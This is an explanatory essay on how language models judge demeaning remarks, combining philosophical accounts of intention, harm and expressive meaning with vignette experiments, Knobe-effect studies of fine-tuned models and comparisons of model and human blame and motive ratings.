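# How language models weigh intention, perception and social context in moral judgements

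## What makes an act demeaning, and how a model's judgement of it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, moral questions such as whether a joke at a colleague's expense went too far or whether a dismissive remark in a meeting was wrong. The answer can depend on what the speaker meant, what the target noticed and felt, or the relationship between them. To find out how much each of these affects a model's judgement, researchers need an account of what is wrong with such remarks and a way to measure how the judgement shifts when one fact in a case changes.

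A demeaning act treats or depicts a person as having lower worth than others. The target is the person or group the actor directs it at. Intention is what the actor aims to do or bring about, excluding consequences the actor merely foresees. Motive is the reason for pursuing that aim, such as spite, duty or amusement. Perception is what the target and any onlookers notice, believe and feel about the act. Social context includes the status, group membership and relationship of the people involved, as well as the setting and its conventions. Those conventions give an act its expressive meaning, which is what it conveys about a person's worth, whatever the actor meant by it.

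For example, a surgeon in a meeting might say of a junior nurse, "let the adults talk". Three details can each vary in two ways, which gives eight versions of the case with the same words. The speaker either means to belittle the target or means the line as friendly banter. The target either hears it and feels humiliated or does not hear it. The speaker is either the surgeon talking about the nurse or the nurse talking about the surgeon.

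### Insult, offence, humiliation and stereotyping

Anyone can insult anyone, and many insults, such as one about a colleague's tie, don't challenge the target's standing as a person. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, holds that to demean someone, the actor must also have some power over them. Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, compares demeaning someone with giving orders. A boss can order an employee to do something, but an employee who tells the boss what to do has only made a rude request, even if the boss complies. On this view, a junior nurse who says "let the adults talk" about a surgeon has insulted the surgeon but not demeaned them. The broader definition above leaves open whether the nurse's remark is demeaning.

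Offence is a reaction that people can have even when nobody has treated anyone as a lesser person, such as when they hear swearing or opinions they dislike. The target of a demeaning remark may also shrug it off and take no offence.

Humiliation is often the first word people use for demeaning treatment, but Hellman argues that either can happen without the other. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman defined humiliation as a face-to-face insult in which the victim goes along with an effort to deny her basic competence in some sphere of life. A parent who dances badly in front of a teenager's friends can humiliate the teenager without intending to, and someone who loses continence in public may feel humiliated although nobody has done anything to them. The prison on Robben Island made black prisoners, including Nelson Mandela, wear short trousers, the clothes of boys, while prisoners of other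 racial groups could wear long ones. Like the surgeon's remark, the rule classed adults with children. On Hellman's reading, it demeaned Mandela but did not humiliate him, because he kept his dignity.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes demeaning from stereotyping in text that language models write. It draws on speech act theory, which separates what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. A stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and it treats the shared trait, which can be flattering, as the mark of a genuine member. A demeaning statement puts a group down by setting it apart, without any such claim about who counts as a genuine member. The paper gives "Gay men are not very masculine" as an example of stereotyping and "Obviously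 bisexuals are messed up" as an example of demeaning.

Their list of demeaning patterns includes likening people to babies or children, which fits "let the adults talk" reasonably well. But the definition covers social groups, and individuals only as members of those groups. It therefore applies if the surgeon puts the nurse down as a nurse or as a woman, but not if the surgeon does so only out of personal dislike.

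### Three accounts of the wrong

Most of the philosophy on this subject concerns discrimination, which means treating people worse because of a trait such as race or sex. The surgeon's remark may not involve discrimination, but the rival explanations of why discrimination is wrong correspond closely to intention, perception and social context, and they can be applied to a single remark with little difficulty.

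One explanation places the wrong in the actor's attitude. In an influential version, the legal theorist Larry Alexander (1992) argues in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong* that it is wrong to treat someone badly out of a mistaken judgement that the person has lower moral worth, however slight the effects. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, widened the fault to include unwarranted hostility towards a kind of person as well as prejudiced beliefs about them. Benjamin Eidelson, in a 2015 book, shifted it from the actor's beliefs to the actor's deliberation. For Eidelson, disrespecting people means giving their interests less weight than they are due, whether or not the actor has a low opinion of them.

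In its simplest form, the attitude account implies that the remark between the surgeon and the nurse is wrong in the four versions where the speaker means to belittle and innocent in the four where the speaker is bantering, no matter who speaks or who hears. But a surgeon might mean to belittle a nurse purely to win an argument, while privately regarding the nurse as a full equal, and so not make the false judgement that Alexander had in mind. Banter can also be wrong on Eidelson's version, because a surgeon who never considers how the nurse will take the joke, but would have done so for a fellow surgeon, discounts the nurse's interests.

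The most serious problem for this account is that attitudes may reflect on a person's character without affecting whether the act is wrong. In *No Disrespect*, Thomsen (2023) gives the example of Adam, a student forming a study group. Because Fatima is Arabic, Adam gives less weight to the benefit she would get from joining. But he also enjoys the company of Arabic people, just enough to offset this, so he invites her along with everyone else. Adam disrespects Fatima, yet his invitation does not seem wrong in any respect. Thomsen concludes that disrespect reflects badly on an agent's character but gives no reason against the act. Hellman (2005) had raised a similar objection to Alexander in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*. If race affects a hiring decision when it should not, the decision is wrong whether or not the employer wanted race to play a part, though the employer's aims affect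 how much blame the employer deserves.

Arneson replies that we can judge the outward act and the spirit in which someone performs it as a package, and call the package impermissible. That seems fair, though it makes the dispute look partly verbal, as Arneson half concedes. Thomsen's example may also work because nothing about the invitation reveals the discount behind it. Remarks, by contrast, are meant to convey something, so it is harder to separate the speaker's contempt from the act. Alexander gave up the account in *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (2016), where he found no existing explanation convincing, including his own.

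A rival explanation is that the remark is wrong because of the suffering it causes. On this view, it is wrong in the four versions where the target hears it and feels humiliated, and the speaker's aim matters only as a guide to how much it will hurt. Harm can also include more than hurt feelings. If colleagues in the meeting take the nurse less seriously afterwards, the nurse is harmed even without hearing the remark. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also counts the small contribution that each discriminatory act makes to a group's disadvantage, and gives extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. Such an account could treat the surgeon's remark as worse than the nurse's.

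The harm account has difficulty with wrongs that seem to harm nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women and convincingly blames her performance. Nobody ever learns the truth, she soon finds a better-paid job, and the firing does not affect the position of women in general. Most people will feel that he wronged her, but it is hard to say what the harm was. Some defenders of the harm account reply that he merely showed a bad character. Others say that a rule against discrimination does the most good when people follow it without exception, even in harmless cases. The first reply gives up the intuition that he wronged her, and the second explains the wrong by the benefits of a general rule rather than by what he did to her. An insult that its target never notices raises the same difficulty, and philosophers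 have argued over such insults at length.

Hellman's account, set out in the 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* and defended in 2014, combines expressive meaning with power. An act demeans if it expresses that the target is less worthy of concern or respect, and if it comes from someone in a position to put the target down. Convention determines what the act expresses. Making black passengers sit at the back of the bus in the segregated American South marked them as inferior, but seating teenagers at the back of a school bus, where they like to sit anyway, has no such meaning. Power depends on what the actor can do to the target, such as fire, jail or mock her, and not on whether she gives in. Hellman argues that the city of Montgomery demeaned Rosa Parks even though she refused to move, and regardless of how she felt about it.

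So all four versions in which the surgeon speaks are demeaning, and none of those in which the nurse speaks are, although the nurse's remark may still be a wrongful insult. Banter can matter here, but only indirectly. If everyone on that ward jokes this way and the nurses regularly say the same line to the surgeon, local convention may give the words a milder meaning. The surgeon's private aim would still have no effect on what they mean.

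An act's conventional meaning may not be enough to make it wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist who utters a slur in a foreign country without knowing what the word means there. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist's ignorance is innocent, little seems wrong with saying it. If it does hurt somebody, or the tourist should have known better, then harm or disrespect explains the wrong without appeal to the word's conventional meaning. A review of Hellman's book, *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, raises the same worry about a custom under which black men tip their hats to white men but white men never tip theirs to black men. If everyone follows the custom freely and nobody minds, it is hard to say whom it wrongs.

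Andrea Sangiovanni, another philosopher in this debate, answers this problem by arguing that some harms exist only because of what an act expresses. People have an interest in having others recognise who they are as valuable, and an act with a degrading public meaning can directly set back that interest. This view keeps expressive meaning important but moves closer to the harm account. Sophia Moreau challenges Hellman's power condition with the example of a male student who shuts a female classmate out of a study group because of her sex. He seems to demean her, though neither has power over the other.

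People who stress disrespect or expressive meaning can agree that harm matters too, and anyone who combines the three accounts will expect each factor to matter to some degree. How much each one affects a language model's answers has to be measured.

### How a model produces a verdict

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, developers use an enormous amount of text to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The text includes advice columns, novels, court judgments, workplace policies and online arguments about who was in the wrong, so a good deal of human moral opinion influences those numbers.

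After the first training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning affects how readily the model condemns, how much it hedges and which considerations it raises when it answers moral questions. Two models with similar first training can therefore reach different verdicts because their developers rewarded different kinds of answer.

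When someone asks how wrong the surgeon's remark was, on a scale from 0 to 10, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it selects a token other than the most likely one. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also sampled, so one run may focus on the surgeon's seniority and the next on the friendly tone, and the two can produce different ratings.

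A single answer is one draw from the range of answers the model might have given. Suppose a model gives 7 with probability 0.3, 8 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.1. Its average rating is 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.8. To account for this variation, researchers ask many times and average the answers, lower the temperature, or read the probabilities directly where the developer makes them available.

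### How a vignette experiment measures a factor's weight

A vignette is a short written case. A vignette experiment presents several versions of the case that differ in one factor at a time. Three factors with two settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The researcher gives the model each version in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and records the rating.

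The table lists the eight versions and what each account, in its simplest form, predicts for them. The ratings in the last column are invented to show the arithmetic and don't come from any model. They run from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10.

| Who speaks of whom | Target hears it | Speaker's aim | Attitude account | Suffering account | Meaning and power | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
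| Nurse of surgeon | No | Banter | – | – | – | 2 |
| Nurse of surgeon | No | Belittle | Wrong | – | – | 5 |
| Nurse of surgeon | Yes | Banter | – | Wrong | – | 3 |
| Nurse of surgeon | Yes | Belittle | Wrong | Wrong | – | 6 |
| Surgeon of nurse | No | Banter | – | – | Wrong | 5 |
| Surgeon of nurse | No | Belittle | Wrong | – | Wrong | 8 |
| Surgeon of nurse | Yes | Banter | – | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
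| Surgeon of nurse | Yes | Belittle | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 9 |

The weight of a factor is the average rating at one setting minus the average at the other. For intention, the four belittling versions average (5 + 6 + 8 + 9) / 4 = 7 and the four bantering ones average (2 + 3 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 4, so the weight is 3. For perception, the versions in which the target hears the remark average 6 and the others average 5, so the weight is 1. For context, the surgeon's remarks average 7 and the nurse's average 4, so the weight is 3. If a model's ratings followed the attitude account alone, intention would have some weight and the other two factors none. This imaginary model's ratings depend on all three factors, with perception weighing least.

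These weights depend on how strongly the story presents each factor. If "feels humiliated" were replaced with "is mildly annoyed", the effect of perception would probably shrink, even though the model hadn't changed. The perception factor also combines hearing the remark with being hurt by it. A more careful design would add a version in which the nurse hears the remark but isn't hurt by it.

The wording of the question also matters, and the disagreement between Hellman and Alexander becomes a practical problem here. If a model's wrongness rating rises by 3 when the surgeon means to belittle, the model may be rating the surgeon, even though the researcher wanted a rating of the remark. Asking separately how wrong the act was and how much blame the speaker deserves at least allows the two ratings to differ.

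Some studies ask for a label, "wrong" or "not wrong", and report a flip rate, which is the share of cases in which a change to the case or the prompt changes the label. Labels don't show how far a model's rating moved. Suppose the imaginary model calls a remark wrong whenever its rating reaches 6, and each factor has four pairs of versions that differ only in that factor. The label flips in two of the four pairs for each of the three factors, which are the speaker's aim, who speaks, and perception (whether the target hears). Perception moves the ratings only a third as far as the other two, but its flip rate is the same because two of its pairs happen to straddle the cut-off.

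In the table, each factor adds the same amount regardless of the other two, so the rating is always 2, plus 3 for belittling intent, plus 1 if the target hears, plus 3 if the surgeon is the speaker. Real judgements may instead involve an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. For example, if the ratings for the four versions in which the target hears nothing changed from 2, 5, 5 and 8 to 3, 4, 4 and 9, belittling intent would add 1 point when the nurse speaks and 5 points when the surgeon does. The average effects of intention and context would both still be 3, so a researcher who looked only at averages could not distinguish a model that adds the factors up from one that gives severe ratings only when a powerful person means harm.

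On Hellman's account, an act must combine disrespectful meaning with power to be demeaning, so the expected interaction is slightly different. An experimenter could test for it by varying both the speaker's rank and the wording, with "let the adults talk" in some versions and "let's hear from the others" in the rest. If a model's judgements of what is demeaning followed her account, the disrespectful wording would raise its ratings when the surgeon speaks and barely change them when the nurse does. The scale can distort the results, because a version that already scores 9 can rise by only one point. A factor that matters a great deal may therefore seem to have less effect near the top of the range.

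## What the actor intended, knew and wanted

People who ask whether the surgeon "meant it" when telling a junior nurse to "let the adults talk" may be asking about the surgeon's intention or motive. The surgeon can intend to make the nurse feel small even if that is only a means of winning an argument. The motive might be spite, or a sincere belief that a little public embarrassment teaches juniors to prepare for meetings.

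A surgeon who just wants the meeting to end might also say the line knowing that it will sting, and so foresee the humiliation without intending it. If the surgeon only suspects that the line might sting, the fault is closer to what lawyers call recklessness. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains recklessness as knowingly running an unreasonable risk and distinguishes it from higher levels of intent. A careless surgeon doesn't think about the risk but should. The mistake can also be innocent. Suppose the surgeon's children wander into the room during a video call and the surgeon says the line to them, but the nurse has just joined and thinks it is about her.

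A surgeon who didn't intend to belittle anyone can truthfully say "I didn't mean it like that", whether the cause was indifference, carelessness or a mix-up. People accept this excuse more readily in some of these cases than in others.

### How people judge unintended slights

A microaggression is a subtle remark that offends members of a minority group and hints at a prejudiced belief about them, such as asking an Asian American where she is "really" from. A faux pas also causes offence, but only because the speaker has made an ordinary mistake, such as telling a father and daughter they make a cute couple. *Ambiguity Under Scrutiny* (Korman, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether observers judge the two differently.

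In the first experiment, 457 people recruited online each read one short story. In one story, a hospital calls in Samantha, a cardiac surgeon, on a Saturday. She enters a patient's room in a white coat, and the patient asks, "When will the doctor be here?" In a second version, Samantha arrives straight from a run, sweaty and in exercise clothes, which gives the patient an innocent reason for the mistake. In the third, the surgeon also wears exercise clothes but is a man. Five other stories, about people of various races, each had three corresponding versions. Participants rated, from 0 to 6, how offended the target was, how much the speaker intended to offend, and how much blame the speaker deserved.

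| Version of the remark | Offence | Intention to offend | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaggression | 4.36 | 2.79 | 4.51 |
| Minority target, innocent explanation available | 3.42 | 2.01 | 3.05 |
| Majority target, innocent explanation available | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.97 |

All the intention ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, so on average people didn't think any of the speakers clearly meant to offend. Yet they blamed the microaggression about 1.5 points more than either faux pas. Its slightly higher intention ratings explain only part of the gap. Intention ratings alone explained 28% of the variation in blame, and adding the version of the story raised this to 35%. The version still mattered when the researchers also took offence ratings into account.

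A second experiment, with 391 people and two of the stories, varied the speaker's stated belief. Blame for the white-coat remark averaged 3.98 when no belief was given and 4.00 when the patient was described as generally assuming that doctors are men. It averaged 3.26 when the patient didn't know who the doctor would be, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Blame fell to 1.92 when the patient assumed Samantha couldn't be the doctor because she wore exercise clothes. Participants seem to have assumed prejudice when nothing else explained the remark. Asked why the speaker said it, 40% of those given no belief mentioned the target's group and criticised the speaker or the comment, compared with 4% of those given an innocent explanation.

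Korman and colleagues interpret this as blame for a kind of negligence. A host who knows about a guest's peanut allergy and doesn't check the food is at fault without wanting to hurt anyone. Similarly, people seem to think that speakers should take care not to hold prejudiced beliefs, and to blame them when a failure to do so leads to a prejudiced remark. The belief alone attracted little blame. A patient who assumed that doctors are men but only said good morning got a blame score of 1.56, not far above the 1.21 for the same greeting with no belief stated. This is consistent with Thomsen's view that hidden disrespect is a defect of character and not a wrong in the act, though the question was about blame for what the speaker had said.

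The design lacked a version with a man in a white coat. Mistaking a doctor in a white coat for a visitor is less excusable than mistaking one in running clothes, whatever the doctor's sex, so participants may have blamed the patient partly for not looking. The written explanations suggest that prejudice was a large part of the reason for the blame, but this fourth version would have shown how large.

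To reproduce this pattern, a language model would at least have to recognise an innocent mistake. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, could usually do so. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it scored nearly full marks on the Faux Pas Recognition Test in both English and German, although it scored 74% in an earlier study with different stories. The test measures whether a reader understands what went wrong in a conversation, so a high score does not show how much blame the model would assign. Experiments on how models treat intention have mostly used other material, such as pollution, deaths and fraud.

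### Why harmful side effects seem intentional

The surgeon who foresees the sting and doesn't care resembles the company chairman in a well-known experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In 2003, Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a chairman whose vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and starts the programme. In the other version, the programme will help the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic studies rebuilt for testing models, reports that in the original study 82% of those who read about the harm said he caused it intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the benefit did. This asymmetry is known as the Knobe effect or side-effect effect.

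Philosophers disagree about whether this effect is an error. Some think that disapproval distorts what should be a factual judgement about the chairman's aims. Knobe has argued that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action, so the effect isn't a bias. Either way, it complicates studies of demeaning remarks. If a model gives high ratings both for the surgeon's intention to humiliate and for the wrongness of the remark, judging the remark wrong may have raised the intention rating, rather than the reverse. Stating the surgeon's aim in the vignette is safer than asking the model to infer it.

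In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) found the asymmetry in four early chatbots. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro called the environmental harm intentional in every valid answer and the benefit intentional in none, while Llama 2 Chat 70b showed a milder asymmetry. All four had already been fine-tuned, so the results couldn't show which stage of training was responsible.

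*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared three fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and gemma-2-9b, before and after fine-tuning. It used 80 scenarios, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a beneficial one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. The researchers collected 283 outputs per model for each scenario, to match the number of participants in an earlier human study, and varied the temperature slightly between runs.

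For each run, they averaged the ratings over the 40 harmful scenarios and separately over the 40 beneficial ones, and then averaged both figures over the 283 runs. The size of the Knobe effect is the difference:

Δ = average intention rating for harm − average intention rating for benefit

A model whose intention ratings ignored whether the side effect was good or bad would score about 0.

| Model | Harm, before | Benefit, before | Δ before | Harm, after | Benefit, after | Δ after |
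|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| gemma-2-9b | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

In all three models, fine-tuning raised the ratings for both kinds of side effect, but much more for harm. The gap between harm and benefit (Δ) also widened in models of other sizes. It rose from −0.05 to 1.70 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from −0.09 to 3.08 in a Gemma model with 2 billion, and from 0.39 to 6.07 in one with 27 billion. In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios, and the gap was 3.15. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that models often amplify human biases, but in their figures only the two larger Gemma models exceed the human gap, and the Llama and Mistral models show about half of it.

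To locate the effect inside the models, the researchers replaced activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Each layer of a model updates these numbers and passes them to the next layer. The researchers ran each scenario through a model's fine-tuned version and its version without fine-tuning. At one layer, they overwrote the fine-tuned version's activations with those from the other version, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers as usual. They repeated this for every layer. Replacing activations at the most effective layer cut Δ from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. Average scores on four standard tests of general ability barely changed, although Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56% to 46%.

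Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the asymmetry and that a few middle-to-late layers encode it. The conclusion about the layers seems too strong. The activations at any layer contain the accumulated effects of all earlier layers, so overwriting them undoes everything that fine-tuning changed up to that point. A successful replacement at layer 15 therefore shows that the later layers can't produce the asymmetry by themselves, but the asymmetry need not be located at layer 15.

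It is also unclear how much the models were responding to the questions before fine-tuning. Their average over 40 scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.6 from run to run. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give about 0.5, since single picks have a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16, and 3.16/√40 = 0.5. So the answers were about as scattered as random numbers, and a model that barely responds to the question can't show much asymmetry. This is compatible with the researchers' explanation. They suggest that models pick up a latent asymmetry from human writing in their first training, and that fine-tuning brings it out by rewarding coherent evaluations. The experiment can't show which part of fine-tuning matters, the examples of good answers or the training on people's preferences.

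### Accidents, failed attempts and carelessness

Psychologists often separate the effect of intention from that of outcome by varying each independently. In a standard case, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and she believes it is one or the other, which makes four versions. It's an accident if she thinks the powder is sugar and the friend dies, and a failed attempt if she thinks it is poison and the friend is fine. Similarly, the surgeon's remark is an accident if it is meant as banter but humiliates the nurse, and a failed attempt if it is meant as a jibe but the nurse takes it as a friendly joke. Someone who judges only by results will condemn the accident but not the failed attempt, and someone who judges only by aims will do the opposite.

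*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on a large set of cases. A model reads about an incident and rates how responsible a character is and how much blame they deserve, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Every case ends badly, so the set includes no failed attempts to cause harm. In one case, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between building A and another building. The general doesn't know that there are workers in building A. The platoon leader does, and picks A. Other cases come from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Some of those may well involve insults, but the dataset has no separate category for them.

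Two psychology experts supplied the human judgements, and the researchers kept only the 7,639 questions on which they agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, chose the same label as the experts 58% of the time. Most models matched the experts' labels more often for responsibility than for blame, but were better at ranking the characters in a story by blame than by responsibility. Yu and colleagues think this is because setting a level of blame means weighing severity and excuses more finely. A model might correctly blame the spiteful surgeon more than the careless one but still assign both too much or too little blame.

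The researchers also examined the activations of five small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect from these activations whether a character acted deliberately, acted freely, knew or should have known what would happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. They then nudged the activations in the direction that a classifier linked with, for example, deliberate action, and checked whether the rating rose and whether the opposite nudge lowered it. For deliberate action and duty, nudges at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers shifted both responsibility and blame ratings in the expected directions in all five models, and had a larger effect than random nudges of the same size. Knowledge had less consistent effects, shifting both ratings in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models. The ability to prevent the outcome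 had the least consistent effect.

The effect of duty is relevant to the microaggression study. Bertram Malle, who co-wrote that study, also helped develop a theory of blame that Yu and colleagues draw on. According to that theory, once people decide that someone caused harm unintentionally, they ask whether the person should have prevented it and could have. Participants seem to have judged the patient who overlooked Samantha in roughly this way. If small models respond to duty similarly, they have at least part of what they need to tell a careless remark from an innocent one.

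But Yu and colleagues' definitions don't fit the surgeon's case very well. They count an action as intentional if the person did it on purpose, whatever result the person wanted. The surgeon says "let the adults talk" on purpose in both the bantering and the belittling versions, so all of them would count as intentional. The study's measure of knowledge also groups people who knew what would happen with people who should have known, which puts the indifferent surgeon and the careless one in the same category. The results therefore show that small models distinguish deliberate acts from others, but not whether they distinguish an aim to belittle from mere disregard.

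An older experiment comes closer to testing that distinction. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, varied whether a harm was a means to something good or only a side effect of it. In one case, an architect renovates a park, which deprives residents of it for a while. The harms were mild because severe ones can hide the effects of other factors. People, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 all found the action less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means. They also judged more harshly when the harm would not have happened otherwise. Whether the character caused the harm or failed to prevent it made no clear difference. The surgeon who belittles the nurse to win an argument uses the humiliation as a means, while for the surgeon who wants to get home it is a side effect. This evidence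 suggests a model would judge the first surgeon more harshly, though both models are now old and the dilemmas are not about how people speak to each other.

Newer tests don't always isolate the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. *CORDA* (2026) gives models a fixed ranking of moral principles and checks whether they apply it. Even when the ranking requires them to minimise total harm, models are more willing to do so by pulling a lever than by harming someone directly in a transplant case. But the two cases differ in directness as well as in whether the harm is a means, and *CORDA* suggests that safety training may have taught the models to avoid anything that looks like direct harm. Pairing each aim with each outcome, including failed attempts, would test intention better than any of these designs.

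### Whether models see the same motives as people

Observers may judge people differently for the same intentional act, depending on each person's motive. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) studies this with a case of fraud. Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Whistleblowing is a useful case for studying motives because people tend to approve of it but also suspect the whistleblower of disloyalty or spite.

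The human ratings came from an earlier study with two samples, one of 125 people and one of 742. Wu and Dreher gave the same four versions to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-120b. For each sample, each model gave 200 valid responses per version, answering as people similar to the participants in age, sex and student status. The models rated Dr Bauer's moral character and four possible motives: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. All ratings ran from 1 to 6.

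The models ranked the four versions much as people did, and in the comparison with the smaller sample their average character ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.95. A correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the ratings themselves differ. If people rate three remarks 4, 5 and 6 for wrongness and a model rates them 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is exactly 1, although the model's rating is two points below the human rating for the mildest remark and two points above it for the worst. In Wu and Dreher's results, Llama's averages correlated with the human ones at 0.92 even though it rated silence (4.09) and going to a newspaper (4.08) almost the same.

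Earlier claims that models could stand in for human participants relied heavily on correlations. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recounts one of the best known, a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5 and people across 464 moral scenarios. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues then compared the actual ratings that two models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, and 940 people gave to 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only 9 distinct scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models gave identical ratings to acts that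 people saw as quite different.

Better calibration might correct ratings that are merely too extreme, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement about motives that Wu and Dreher found. The table uses the smaller human sample and shows how much each average rating changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
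|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought a whistleblower acted more from duty and more from hostility than a silent colleague, but no more from a wish to help others. All five models rated the whistleblower higher on the wish to help, and three rated the whistleblower lower on hostility. Averaged over all the versions, the models rated the wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

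Hostility also seemed to matter less to the models' ratings of Dr Bauer's character than to people's. After accounting for the other motives, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower among people, but between 0.07 points lower and 0.01 points higher among the models. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini-2.5-Pro, which narrowly missed the threshold.

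This finding is weaker than the one in the table. The researchers controlled whether Dr Bauer reported the fraud, so they can attribute the changes in the ratings to that, but they did not control how hostile Dr Bauer seemed. Each respondent rated motives and character together, and a low opinion of someone's character could lead to a suspicion of hostility just as easily as the reverse. Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of responses also gave the maximum score to all three questions about duty, and when ratings hardly vary, it is difficult to estimate how they relate to anything else. The study used a single scenario and models from 2024 and 2025.

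None of these experiments on models was designed to test demeaning acts, so it is unclear whether a model would be as charitable towards the surgeon as Wu and Dreher's models were towards Dr Bauer. Dr Bauer's case involved reporting fraud, which most people approve of. The models that Grizzard and colleagues tested judged bad acts more harshly than people did, which suggests that a model might attribute more spite to the surgeon than people would. A direct test would state the motive in the vignette, with the surgeon belittling the nurse out of spite in one version and to teach juniors a lesson in another. The words and the aim would be the same in both, so any difference in the blame ratings would be due to the motive.

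## What the target notices and feels

Noticing an insult and being hurt by it are separate. When the surgeon says "let the adults talk", the nurse may be out of earshot, or she may hear the words and assume they are about someone else. She may also understand them but not be hurt, because she thinks the surgeon is a fool. She can't feel humiliated by the remark until she learns of it, which may be weeks later when a colleague mentions it. People who partly accept a put-down tend to feel humiliated or ashamed, while people who reject it as unjust tend to feel angry.

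The others in the meeting may laugh, wince or quietly start to take the nurse less seriously, all without her knowledge. One can also ask how a reasonable observer would take the remark, regardless of how anyone in the room reacted. Courts use such an observer to decide cases about negligence, consent and contracts. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) recounts two centuries of debate among legal scholars over whether this figure represents how ordinary people do judge or how they ought to. The difference matters on a ward where everybody laughs at jokes about nurses, because a typical member of staff would find the surgeon's line harmless, while an ideal observer might still see contempt in it.

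### Can a remark wrong someone who never hears it?

Hellman's account of demeaning acts supplies most of an argument that the surgeon can wrong a nurse who hears nothing:

1. An act demeans a person if it expresses that she is worth less than others and comes from someone with power over her.
2. What an act expresses depends on shared conventions, and not on whether she notices it or minds.
3. Power depends on what the actor can do to her, and not on how she responds.
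4. So an act can demean a person who doesn't notice it or isn't hurt by it.
5. To demean a person is to wrong her.
6. So an act can wrong a person who doesn't notice it or isn't hurt by it.

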